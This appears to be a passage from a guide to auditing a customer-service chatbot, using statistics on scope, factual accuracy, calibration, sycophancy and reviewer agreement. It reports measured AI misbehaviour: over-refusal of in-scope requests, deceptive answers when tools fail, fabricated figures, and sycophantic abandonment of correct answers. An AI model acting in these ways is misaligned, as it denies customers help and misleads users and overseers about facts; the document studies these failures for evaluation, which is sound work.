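The in-domain class had 50 questions for each agent. A model wrote them, and the researchers kept only those that three annotators all judged to be in scope. The plain out-of-domain class had 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as astronomy and accounting, the same for every agent. Most models refused far fewer of these questions when Lei and colleagues reworded them to look like part of the agent's job. The researchers ran everything in English, Chinese and Hindi on 20 open models, and in English on six closed ones. These are some of the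 English results:

| Model | In-domain questions accepted | Plain out-of-domain questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |

The best models of the time handled both classes well, but some others constantly made one error and almost never made the other. These results don't predict the error rates a water company would see. Few customers ask a chatbot about astronomy, and keeping only the questions on which annotators agreed unanimously removed the doubtful in-domain ones that take up much of a reviewer's time.

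Lei and colleagues combine the two abilities into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate. GPT-4o mini scores 77.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 60.1. The score weights both abilities equally, which suits a benchmark, but nine in ten of Marlow's conversations contain only in-scope requests, so the order could easily reverse there. At the plain-question rates in the table, GPT-4o mini would make about 128 errors in the 400 conversations, nearly all of them over-refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 37.

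The same arithmetic applies to stricter prompts. A rise of one percentage point in over-refusal affects nine times as many of Marlow's conversations as a fall of one point in out-of-scope answers. Lei and colleagues measured the effect of stricter prompts by adding the paragraphs of the system prompt one at a time. With the full prompt instead of the first paragraph alone, Mistral 24B refused 99.9% of plain out-of-domain questions, up from 88.9%, but accepted only 71.7% of in-domain ones, down from 90.6%. The trade-off was much better for Llama 3.3 70B, whose refusals of out-of-domain questions rose from 18.4% to 70.7% while its acceptance of in-domain ones fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%.

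They also added a reminder after each question to focus on the system prompt. GPT-5's results changed little on either class of question. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused about one percentage point more of the plain out-of-domain questions, but its acceptance of in-domain questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. An operator that tightens a prompt therefore has to measure both errors again on its own model. If it checks only the out-of-scope answers, it may report an improvement while the chatbot refuses many more customers who need help with their bills.

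Lei and colleagues argue that even a harmless off-topic answer matters, because an agent that gives one has lost control and may be open to worse failures. They have some evidence from a test of one agent on five models, in which they asked plain out-of-domain questions just after the model had answered an out-of-domain request. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0%, two other models also got much worse, and the remaining two hardly changed. This suggests that breaches may cluster within a conversation. It doesn't show that a chatbot that helps with homework will also give unauthorized refunds, so the auditor should report the rates for topic, advice and authority separately.

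Newer models still often fail when a request is partly in scope and partly out of scope. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues reported tests of nine models on 900 such mixed questions for 30 invented companies. The models got 33.1% wrong on average, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. When five of the models were tested on the same policies one at a time, their error rates were 2.4% to 4.2%. Liu and colleagues also put 30 mixed questions to each of three American city chatbots, and 44 of the 90 replies were wrong. They had designed the questions to make a chatbot likely to satisfy one rule and miss another, and they say the result for the city chatbots doesn't estimate the error rate in ordinary use.

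### Filters that check the topic first

Some services use a separate filter as well as the system prompt to enforce scope. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, has a help desk for scientists who submit data. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model classifies each message to the help desk as on-topic or off-topic before the software searches any documents. The filter lets through greetings, questions about submitting and checking structures, and related questions about laboratory methods. It rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam.

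A second layer handles questions that pass the filter but have no answer in the documents. The system prompt instructs the model to reply that it can't answer and to direct the user to a feedback form that reaches the support team. Chithari and colleagues report that the help desk handled common questions well in internal tests, but they give no error rates for the filter.

Branco and colleagues measured how well a filter keeps their own public-services chatbot within its domain. The software finds up to ten page or section titles that best match the question, and a model checks whether the question fits any of them. The filter caught 86% of 42 out-of-domain questions, some of which were deliberately confusing, and wrongly rejected 6% of about 250 in-domain questions. The researchers judge that the chatbot leans toward caution, which protects the provider's reputation but leaves some questions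 unanswered.

These were test questions, but they show how a filter might affect Marlow. With the same error rates, Marlow would answer about 6 of the 40 out-of-scope requests instead of 12, but would wrongly refuse in about 22 of the other 360 conversations instead of 9. Total errors would rise from 21 to about 28. The operator might still want the filter if an unauthorised promise does far more harm than a wrong refusal, but a filter that checks only the topic won't stop Marlow from promising £50 to a customer with a leak.

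If the software discards the messages that a filter turns away, or stores them somewhere else, the sample will contain none of the filter's over-refusals and Marlow will look better than it is. The sampling frame has to include those messages, and the auditor can sample them as a separate stratum to measure how often the filter wrongly refuses.

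## Scoring epistemic quality

A courteous reply that gives the wrong amount for a water bill would meet Marlow's persona and scope criteria. To catch the mistake, the auditor has to check what the fictional company's assistant states as fact and how it states it.

| Question | What the reviewer compares | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Is each claim true? | The claim with the facts at the time | "Your bill is £184", when it is £148 |
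| Did the chatbot's documents support it? | The claim with the passages and records Marlow received | "A repair crew is on its way", when no record mentions a crew |
| Does the wording show fitting confidence? | The wording with the strength of the evidence | "The water will be back by six", from an estimate |
| Does Marlow change its answer to please the customer? | The answers before and after the customer objects | "You're right, there's no standing charge", when there is one |

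The first two questions often have different answers. If the knowledge base contains last year's standing charge, Marlow's claim can be supported but false, and the operator needs to correct the file. If Marlow guesses that a crew is on its way and happens to be right, the claim is true but unsupported, and the same guess will mislead another customer.

### Checking one claim at a time

A reply can contain several claims, so the reviewer starts by listing them. Suppose a customer asks why a bill has gone up, and Marlow answers:

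> Your bill for April to June is £148, and you used 12 cubic metres more than last quarter. That is probably because of a leak. The standing charge is £9 a month, and you can claim an allowance after the repair.

The reviewer looks up each claim, labels it, and notes how firmly Marlow stated it.

| Claim | What the reviewer finds | Label | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill for April to June is £148. | The account record has the same amount | Correct | Flat |
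| The customer used 12 cubic metres more than last quarter. | The meter readings give 21 | Incorrect | Flat |
| A leak caused the rise. | Nobody has inspected the pipes | Unsupported | Hedged |
| The standing charge is £9 a month. | The current tariff agrees | Correct | Flat |
| The customer can claim an allowance after the repair. | Two current company pages conflict | Disputed | Flat |

"Unsupported" here means the reviewer found no good evidence either way, and "disputed" means good sources conflict. A separate field records whether the claim appears in the material Marlow received.

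OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes full instructions for a similar procedure carried out by the model o3. First, o3 lists the factual claims in a reply. It then checks them in batches of ten, searching the web up to three times per claim, and marks each one true, false or unsure. The rules for listing claims would suit human reviewers too. Each claim must be one sentence that makes sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns, and a repeated claim counts once.

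OpenAI lists only claims relevant to the question. Marlow's auditor should probably list every claim, because a false aside about water quality can do as much harm as a false answer.

Splitting a reply into separate claims can introduce errors that the reply didn't contain. If Marlow writes that a customer may qualify for an allowance and the reviewer lists "the customer qualifies", the reviewer may mark a false claim that Marlow didn't make. OpenAI's instructions therefore count an error only if the evidence contradicts both the original reply and the rewritten claim.

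The error rate also depends on how finely the reviewer splits a reply into claims. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims, with "politician" and "attorney" counted separately. If the answer had given the wrong year for the end of his presidency, one of the six claims would be wrong, an error rate of 17%. A reviewer who split the same answer into three larger claims would report 33%. The codebook needs a few example replies already split into claims so that all reviewers split replies the same way.

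Greetings, apologies and questions usually contain no claims to check, but instructions usually do. "Turn the stopcock clockwise" implies that doing so will shut off the water, which a reviewer can look up. Forecasts are harder to score because the outcome is a poor test of what Marlow could have known. The reviewer should rewrite "the water will be back by six" as a claim about what the repair notice said, and check it against the notice as it stood at the time.

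Reviewers also need to see whether Marlow's lookups worked. If the account lookup failed and Marlow quoted a balance anyway, the figure is made up, even if it looks plausible. OpenAI tested for this in 2025 by disabling browsing tools or making them return errors. It classed 61% of o3's replies as deceptive, but 11% of those from GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Newer models have improved further. In a simpler test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the search tool was unavailable, and GPT-6 Astra failed to mention this about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

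De-identification can interfere with fact-checking too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts on prompts representative of ChatGPT use, but OpenAI believes its de-identification software may have caused false positives. Marlow's reviewers could also flag an accurate statement as fabricated if a stand-in replaced a street name in the customer's message but not in the repair notice.

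### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between expressed confidence and the observed share of correct claims. If a chatbot makes 100 claims with 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. An auditor can't judge calibration from one claim, so they group the checked claims by the wording used to express confidence.

A claim counts as hedged if the customer would learn from the reply that this particular claim might be wrong. Under the codebook, "it should be back by six" counts as flat because it doesn't meet that test. A permanent notice under the chat window that answers may contain mistakes doesn't make a claim hedged either.

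Suppose Marlow's reviewers were able to label 300 claims correct or incorrect. They treat unhedged wording as 95% confidence and hedged wording as 70%.

| Wording | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Expressed confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 240 | 216 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Hedged | 60 | 45 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The mean calibration gap, which researchers usually call the expected calibration error, weights each group's gap by its share of the claims:

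> mean calibration gap = Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of claims in group i, N is the total number of claims, aᵢ is the share of the group's claims that are correct, and cᵢ is the confidence expressed by the wording of those claims. For Marlow, this gives (240 ÷ 300) × 5 + (60 ÷ 300) × 5 = 5 points.

The formula uses the absolute value of each gap so that overconfidence and underconfidence don't cancel. Marlow was overconfident when it made claims without hedging and underconfident when it hedged. With signed gaps, these errors would partly cancel, leaving only the 3-point difference between its average expressed confidence (90%) and its overall accuracy (87%).

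The result depends heavily on reading flat wording as 95% confidence and hedged wording as 70%. Other readings of the same 300 claims are easy to defend.

| Flat wording means | Hedged wording means | Mean calibration gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 5 points |
| 99% | 75% | 7.2 points |
| 99% | 60% | 10.2 points |
| 90% | 75% | 0 points |

The transcripts can't show which of these readings is right. A customer who hears "your refund will arrive on Friday" may well take it as certain, in which case treating it as 95% confidence is too generous to Marlow. The operator could ask a few dozen customers how sure various phrases sound to them. The auditor should record the chosen reading in the codebook before scoring starts, and report the gap under at least one other reading. The problem disappears only if the chatbot states its confidence as a number, as the models did in the exam study by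 Choi, Kuai and colleagues.

Chance also affects the gap. The 95% Wilson interval for the flat claims runs from 85.5% to 93.2%, so 95% lies just outside it. The interval for the hedged claims runs from 62.8% to 84.2%, which includes 70%, so Marlow's underconfidence may be due to chance. Both intervals should be wider, because claims from the same reply are not independent. Because the formula ignores the direction of errors, chance errors don't cancel out, and a perfectly calibrated chatbot with the same two groups would still show an average gap of nearly 2 points.

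Reviewers can compare how often hedged and unhedged claims are correct without assuming how much confidence each wording expresses. Hedged claims were wrong 25% of the time and unhedged ones 10%, so Marlow's hedges give customers some useful warning. But 24 of the 39 wrong claims had no hedge, and those 24 are more useful to an operator than the calibration gap. Reviewers can score only the wording this way, because customers never see doubt that appears only in the model's reasoning.

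Leaving out the unsupported and disputed claims can make Marlow look more accurate than it is. If there were 20 of them, accuracy over all 320 claims would lie between 82% and 88%, depending on how many were true. A large number of such claims is itself a finding, because it means Marlow often states things that nobody at the company can confirm.

### Wrong claims and wrong replies

Marlow's 39 errors make up 13% of its 300 checked claims. If those claims came from 100 replies with three claims each, the errors could all be in 13 replies or be spread over 39, so the share of replies with at least one error could be anywhere from 13% to 39%. The actual share can be found only in the reviewers' records.

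OpenAI published figures in both units in August 2025. It had several models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled, and a grading model with web access looked for major and minor factual errors. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
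| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates for GPT-5-thinking are almost equal, but the first counts errors of any size and the second only major ones. The table implies that this model makes about 7.5 claims per reply. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, about 29% of replies would contain an error of some size. For o3, the same calculation gives about 70%. Errors tend to cluster, so the true shares are probably lower, but they could still be several times the rates for major errors.

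The gap between the models also depends on whether claims or whole replies are scored. o3's claims were wrong almost three times as often as GPT-5-thinking's, while its replies contained a major error more than four times as often. The second comparison is more relevant to a customer who acts on a reply as a whole.

These figures depend on the grading model, so OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which is plausible, since human reviewers miss errors too. But the check couldn't reveal claims that the grader had failed to extract. Disagreement on one claim in four is also large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the absolute rates could be well off, at least if the checked claims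 were a typical mix. The comparison between models is more trustworthy because the same grader scored all of them, but it could still be biased if the grader misjudges one model's style more often than another's.

### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI's newer models make fewer factual errors, which its 2026 system cards measure on three sets of prompts. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which introduced the model that ChatGPT used for quick answers from May, uses factuality-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that replaced it in August, uses the same sets. Both cards report the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one error.

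In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were more than 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that the underlying rates do not reflect how common errors are in production, because it chose the prompts most likely to produce errors.

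OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra uses user-flagged conversations to measure whether a reply contains any error and whether the model repeats the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones.

None of these results updates the 4.5% and 4.8% figures from 2025. Reducing the old figure by 60% would be a mistake because the prompts and the baseline model are different. An operator that wants a current rate for its own chatbot needs a new measurement.

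Even one model's figures can change from card to card. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 put GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims at 1.1% and its rate of replies with major errors at 7.3%. The first rate is about three-quarters lower than in the August 2025 card, but the second is about 50% higher. An improvement in the model is unlikely to explain both changes. If Aigazine copied the numbers correctly, the prompts, the grader or the method of counting claims probably changed. Aigazine gives 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which can be fairly compared only with the GPT-5 figures from the same card.

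The measure of repeated errors is worth copying. After correcting a wrong deadline in the knowledge base, Marlow's operator can resend the questions that produced the wrong answer and see whether the error comes back. As with other targeted checks, the results do not count toward the violation rate.

### Saying less, saying nothing definite

A chatbot can lower its error rate per reply by making fewer claims, which may have contributed to the 2025 results. By the figures above, GPT-5-main made about 6.5 claims per reply and GPT-4o about 7.8. GPT-5-main's claims were wrong 26% less often, and because it also made fewer of them, its replies contained 38% fewer wrong claims. Customers also received fewer correct claims per reply, 5.9 instead of 6.8, which is a loss only if they needed the missing ones.

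The opposite happened with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On conversations that users had flagged, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per reply. For example, a reply with ten claims, each with a 4% chance of error, has a 34% chance of containing at least one error. If the chance per claim falls to 3.1% but the reply grows to 13 claims, the result is still 34%.

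Neither unit is enough without a count of what the reply got right, because a vague reply can score well without answering the question. When a customer asks why a bill rose by £40, "bills can change for many reasons" is true of any bill, so it scores 100% for accuracy. It already counts as declined under the scope criteria, and it shouldn't get credit for accuracy either.

The reviewer can fix this by listing the facts a good answer needs before reading Marlow's reply. For the £40 question, these might be the old usage, the new usage, the tariff, and what to do about a suspected leak. A reply that gives all four facts but gets one wrong has an error rate of 25% and covers three of the four. A reply that gives only the tariff, correctly, has an error rate of zero but covers only one. Reporting both numbers prevents an operator from preferring the second reply by accident.

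Counting facts can reward long answers. OpenAI had this problem with HealthBench, a test of medical answers in which longer replies have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, and now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Before that adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1. GPT-5.1's answers were much longer, so its score fell to 50.9 after the adjustment, while GPT-5's fell to 57.7. Marlow's three-sentence limit removes most of the incentive to pad, and reviewers give credit only for facts on their list of those needed.

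A reply can also mislead by omission when every claim in it is true. Marlow might tell a customer that the company pays compensation for a long interruption but leave out that claims must arrive within 28 days. *End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) uses a model judge to check whether an answer has missing or excess information and, if it does, whether that affects the answer's meaning or completeness. For Marlow, the reviewer can check whether the missing fact would have changed what the customer did next. The 28-day deadline would have, so the reviewer should fail the reply and record an omission rather than a false claim.

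### How to score "I don't know"

Under the scope criteria, "I don't know" is correct if the company's records don't contain the answer, and an over-refusal if they do. Marlow hasn't made a wrong claim in either case, so auditors need to count these replies separately.

Dang and colleagues generated 300 questions from 50 Vietnamese news articles and put them to a chatbot that could search the articles. Three annotators marked each answer true, false or not given, using the last label for refusals and irrelevant replies. By majority vote, 239 answers were true, 30 were false and 31 were not given. Counting the not-given answers as false would have raised the apparent error rate from 10% to about 20%. They point out that the two failures need different repairs, since a false answer may mean that the operator should adjust the model, while a missing one may mean that the knowledge base needs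 more material.

A score that counts only right answers rewards guessing. OpenAI illustrates this with the results of two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of attempts | Wrong, as a share of all answers that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
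| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

o4-mini scored two percentage points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini on right answers, but it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. A water company would normally penalize wrong answers even more heavily, because a customer who is told "I'm not sure, please call us" can still find out the answer.

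People have used the term "hallucination rate" for several of these columns. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 86%. A newsletter by karozieminski explains that this is how often the model guessed instead of abstaining, out of the questions it didn't get right. GPT-5.5 was right 57% of the time, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrong and admitted ignorance on about 6%. OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA is the share of all questions with a wrong answer. An audit report should spell out the fraction instead of using the term.

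Some questions can't be answered because something is missing. If a customer writes "here is my meter" but forgets to attach the photo, Marlow should ask for it. Older models did badly at this. In 2025, OpenAI removed the images from a test about charts and classed 87% of o3's replies as deceptive, against 9% for GPT-5-thinking. But on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary information, even GPT-5-thinking recognised only 53% of the cases where it should have abstained. Reviewers have to know which attachments arrived, or they may pass an invented meter reading.

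### Sycophancy in the log

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Marlow's codebook already has a criterion for praising the customer, which should stay separate from sycophancy because a reply can praise a customer effusively and still stick to the right answer, or abandon the right answer to please the customer while sounding cold.

The most visible form of sycophancy in a log is a correct answer that Marlow abandons under pressure. Reviewers look for turns in which the customer disputes something Marlow said, then record whether the first answer was correct, whether the customer offered new evidence, and what Marlow did next. Marlow should change a wrong answer, even if the customer merely insisted. If it changes a correct answer because the customer supplied a new meter reading, that may be a mistake, but it isn't sycophancy. Marlow fails the criterion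 when it changes a correct answer and the customer gave no new reason to do so.

The scoring rules should also cover partial retreats, which reviewers will miss if they look only for outright reversals. Suppose the chatbot has correctly said that a charge applies to every account, and the user objects. Replying "I understand that's frustrating, but the charge applies to every account" passes, while "It may depend on your account" counts as a retreat.

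Suppose customers in 20 of the 400 sampled conversations disputed a correct answer without new evidence, and Marlow gave in to 6 of them. That is 1.5% of conversations but 30% of disputes (Wilson interval 15% to 52%). As with out-of-scope requests, the rate among disputes describes the chatbot better. An operator that wants a more precise estimate could search the log for more disputes and draw a separate random sample of them.

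OpenAI has measured sycophancy on live traffic as well as on a fixed set of messages. In spring 2025 it withdrew a version of GPT-4o for being sycophantic, and it then trained GPT-5 to avoid sycophancy. On the fixed messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5-main, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one, a random sample of replies showed that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two methods agree fairly well here. But we can't tell from a relative drop how common sycophancy was, since a fall from 10% of replies to 3% and one from 1% to 0.3% are both drops of 70%. A random sample can provide the actual rates.

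### Testing what the customer's opinion changed

Much sycophancy happens without the chatbot reversing an earlier answer. Suppose a customer writes "My bill has doubled, so the meter must be faulty, right?" and Marlow agrees, although the records suggest a leak. Marlow may have agreed to please the customer, or it may tell everyone with a doubled bill that the meter is faulty. The transcript is the same in both cases, so reviewers can mark the claim as incorrect but can't tell why Marlow made it.

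Agreement with a customer who is right is just as hard to interpret. If the meter is faulty, "yes" is correct, but an auditor can't tell from the log whether Marlow would also have agreed with a customer who blamed a leak.

The auditor can test whether the customer's opinion influenced Marlow's answer by using a counterfactual prompt, a copy of the conversation that changes only that opinion and keeps the system prompt, documents and account records the same. One version asks neutrally what might have doubled the bill, and another suggests a leak instead of a faulty meter. Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, the auditor should run each version many times. If Marlow blames the meter in 11 of 20 runs of the original and 1 of 20 runs of the neutral version, the customer's suggestion probably made the difference. If it blames the meter in 11 runs of the original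 and 10 of the neutral version, Marlow has a factual problem, and training or instructing it to disagree with customers wouldn't help.

To estimate how common the effect is, the auditor has to apply the same changes to a random sample of the conversations in which customers expressed an opinion.

The auditor should compare the replayed versions with each other, not with the logged reply, because a replay never quite reproduces the original situation. OpenAI regularly has models write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations, and it reports in the GPT-5.5 card that replayed GPT-5.4 Thinking showed different rates of bad behaviour from the same model in production, sometimes by a significant margin. If the replays of both versions share the same distortion, most of it should cancel when the auditor subtracts one rate from the other. The method also requires the model that produced the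 log, so the auditor should run the replays before the operator switches to a new model.

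## Human reviewers: agreement and error

Reviewers miss faults, flag acceptable replies and interpret the same criterion differently. Neither the violation rates given so far nor their confidence intervals account for these errors. An auditor can measure some of this error, but only by planning for it before scoring starts.

### Setting up the review

The right reviewer depends on the criterion. Almost any careful reader can judge whether Marlow, the fictional water company's assistant, was courteous, but checking a standing charge requires someone who knows the tariffs. The people who wrote the system prompt make poor reviewers because they know what they meant and may pass replies that fit their intention but not the prompt's wording. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) suggests using an "exam set" of items with known answers to find reviewers who lack the knowledge for a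 task, and attention checks to find those who aren't reading closely.

Training repeats the steps of the pilot with all the reviewers and a shared batch of conversations, but tests the reviewers instead of the codebook. The benefit may not last. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement among three annotators fell sharply in the weeks after two rounds of training on 65 tweets.

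In the real sample, one reviewer scores each of the 400 conversations, and a second reviewer scores a random 100 of them without seeing the first set of scores. Neither should know which version of the model wrote a reply, because a reviewer who expects the new model to be better may well score it higher. If two versions of the system prompt need different criteria, reviewers will know which prompt was in use, but the auditor can still hide the model version.

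A third person settles disagreements using the transcript and both reviewers' written reasons, with the names removed, because in an open discussion the more senior or more stubborn reviewer may win. The third person cites the codebook rule that decides each case, or asks the operator for a ruling if no rule applies.

The auditor keeps the reviewers' original scores as well as the settled ones. Without the originals, nobody can calculate how often the reviewers disagreed, or notice if the third person nearly always sided with the same reviewer.

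### Kappa and rare faults

Suppose two reviewers check the same 100 conversations for unauthorised promises. Each flags five, but only two conversations are on both lists.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 2 | 3 |
| First reviewer passes | 3 | 92 |

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94 of 100 conversations, so their raw agreement is 94%. Most of that agreement could be chance, because two people who each flagged 5% of conversations at random would agree on 90.5% of them on average (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05).

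Kappa corrects for this. *AdversaBench* (2026), a test of language models that uses several model judges, gives the standard formula:

> kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, so the reviewers achieved 37% of the agreement available beyond chance, which looks poor. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and 0.80 as the minimum in many texts.

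But kappa depends on how common the fault is as well as on how carefully people read. If each reviewer had flagged 50 conversations and 47 of those were the same, they would still have disagreed on six, but kappa would have been 0.88. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), domain experts labelled items that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.067.

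The usual remedy is prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets chance agreement at one half, as if faults and passes were equally common. For two possible verdicts, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, which is 0.88 for these reviewers. The adjustment keeps the rarity of faults from lowering the score, but the result is only the raw agreement on a different scale. With the same raw agreement, it would be 0.88 even if the reviewers had never flagged the same conversation.

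| Flags per reviewer | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Prevalence-adjusted kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 5 | 2 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 40% |
| 3 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0% |

Positive agreement, in the last column, is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags. In the middle row it is 4 ÷ 10, so when one reviewer flags a conversation, there is a 40% chance that the other does too. An audit report should include this figure because the violation rate counts only flagged conversations. Both reviewers would report a rate of 5%, and an operator who compared only the rates would not learn that the reviewers mostly flagged different conversations.

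The report should also give the counts. The reviewers flagged only eight conversations between them, and one more shared flag would raise kappa from 0.37 to 0.58 and positive agreement from 40% to 60%, so readers should not give either figure much weight.

A random sample of 100 conversations will often contain too few faults to measure how well reviewers agree on them. Suppose the first reviewer flags 12 of Marlow's 400 conversations, and three of those are among the 100 that the second reviewer also scores. The auditor can add the other nine to the second reviewer's queue, mixed in with the rest so that they don't stand out. Those nine give more evidence about whether the first reviewer's flags were right, but the auditor should calculate kappa from only the random 100.

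Removing flags that turn out to be wrong can only lower the violation rate, so the audit also needs to estimate how many faults the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer can do this by checking the 97 conversations in the random 100 that the first reviewer passed. If one of them has a real fault, the estimate is about four missed faults among all 388 conversations the first reviewer passed. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 22, so the number of missed faults remains very uncertain even after a careful second review.

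### When reviewers agree and are wrong

High agreement doesn't show that the reviewers are right. If both believe last year's standing charge still applies, they will both pass a reply that wrongly quotes it, and every figure in the table will improve.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports how often people judge facts correctly. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They recruited 475 people through the website Prolific, without selecting for fact-checking skill, to research the sentences online and rate them. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority of about five ratings per sentence raised this only to 80.6%.

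If the raters' mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right less often, which suggests that people tended to be wrong about the same sentences, perhaps because the evidence was hard to find or easy to misread. Adding reviewers corrects individual slips but does little about mistakes that most of them make. OpenAI's check of the grader for GPT-5 also suggested that people had overlooked real errors.

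In this study, a rating counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three people specially trained in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues checked some of those verdicts and found them very accurate, but the trained raters could also have made the same mistakes as each other.

Practice may improve accuracy more than bonuses do. In a repeat of the test with the same pool of people, individual accuracy without assistance rose to 82.7%, though the people who stayed in the pool may also have been more motivated. In a separate test on harder sentences, offering a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy raised the average only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

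*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, suggests what kinds of error people miss. Three academic researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two analysts scored the same answers before studying the evaluators' comments. The study had three rounds, with 10, 7 and 6 prompts.

The evaluators answered separate questions about properties such as correctness, depth and relevance, but their comments showed that they often mixed these up. They tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor. When one chatbot planned a journey, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance because the answer contained no actual train schedule. A second made a similar complaint but gave a middling score, and a third gave the top score without comment.

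The last round asked about things that don't exist, such as a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's Gemini replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it, and none of the evaluators reported this. The study shows that a form with many separate questions doesn't guarantee separate judgements, but it can't show how often fluency misleads people because it has no control group and doesn't count the errors that evaluators missed. Marlow's auditor could have one person check the claims against the company's records and another score manner, so that a pleasant tone is less likely to influence the verdict on a bill. This would require a second reading of every reply.

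Signs of confidence can mislead people too. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a medicine. Some answers were wrong; one advised watering a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a high- or low-confidence cue, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right.

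Participants who saw a confidence cue rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and incorrect answers at 3.62. They rated answers with a high-confidence cue at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence cue at 3.62. The cue was arbitrary, yet it affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

These were ordinary users giving their impressions, and they weren't told to research the answer, so trained reviewers would probably do better. Still, the auditor should hide any confidence score the software attaches to a reply. Confident wording is harder to hide because reviewers also have to score it. One reviewer can list the claims in plain language for another to check, as long as someone then compares any error with the original wording.

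### Giving reviewers an AI assistant

An operator may give reviewers an AI assistant that looks up facts, hoping to save time. Jain and colleagues tested this with separate groups of raters, who saw different parts of the assistant's work. The assistant's verdicts were right for 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. The researchers focused on those 280, where human raters were more accurate than the assistant.

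Without help, raters judged these sentences correctly 67.3% of the time. Raters who saw search results and web page quotations, but not the assistant's reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3%. No other form of help clearly improved accuracy.

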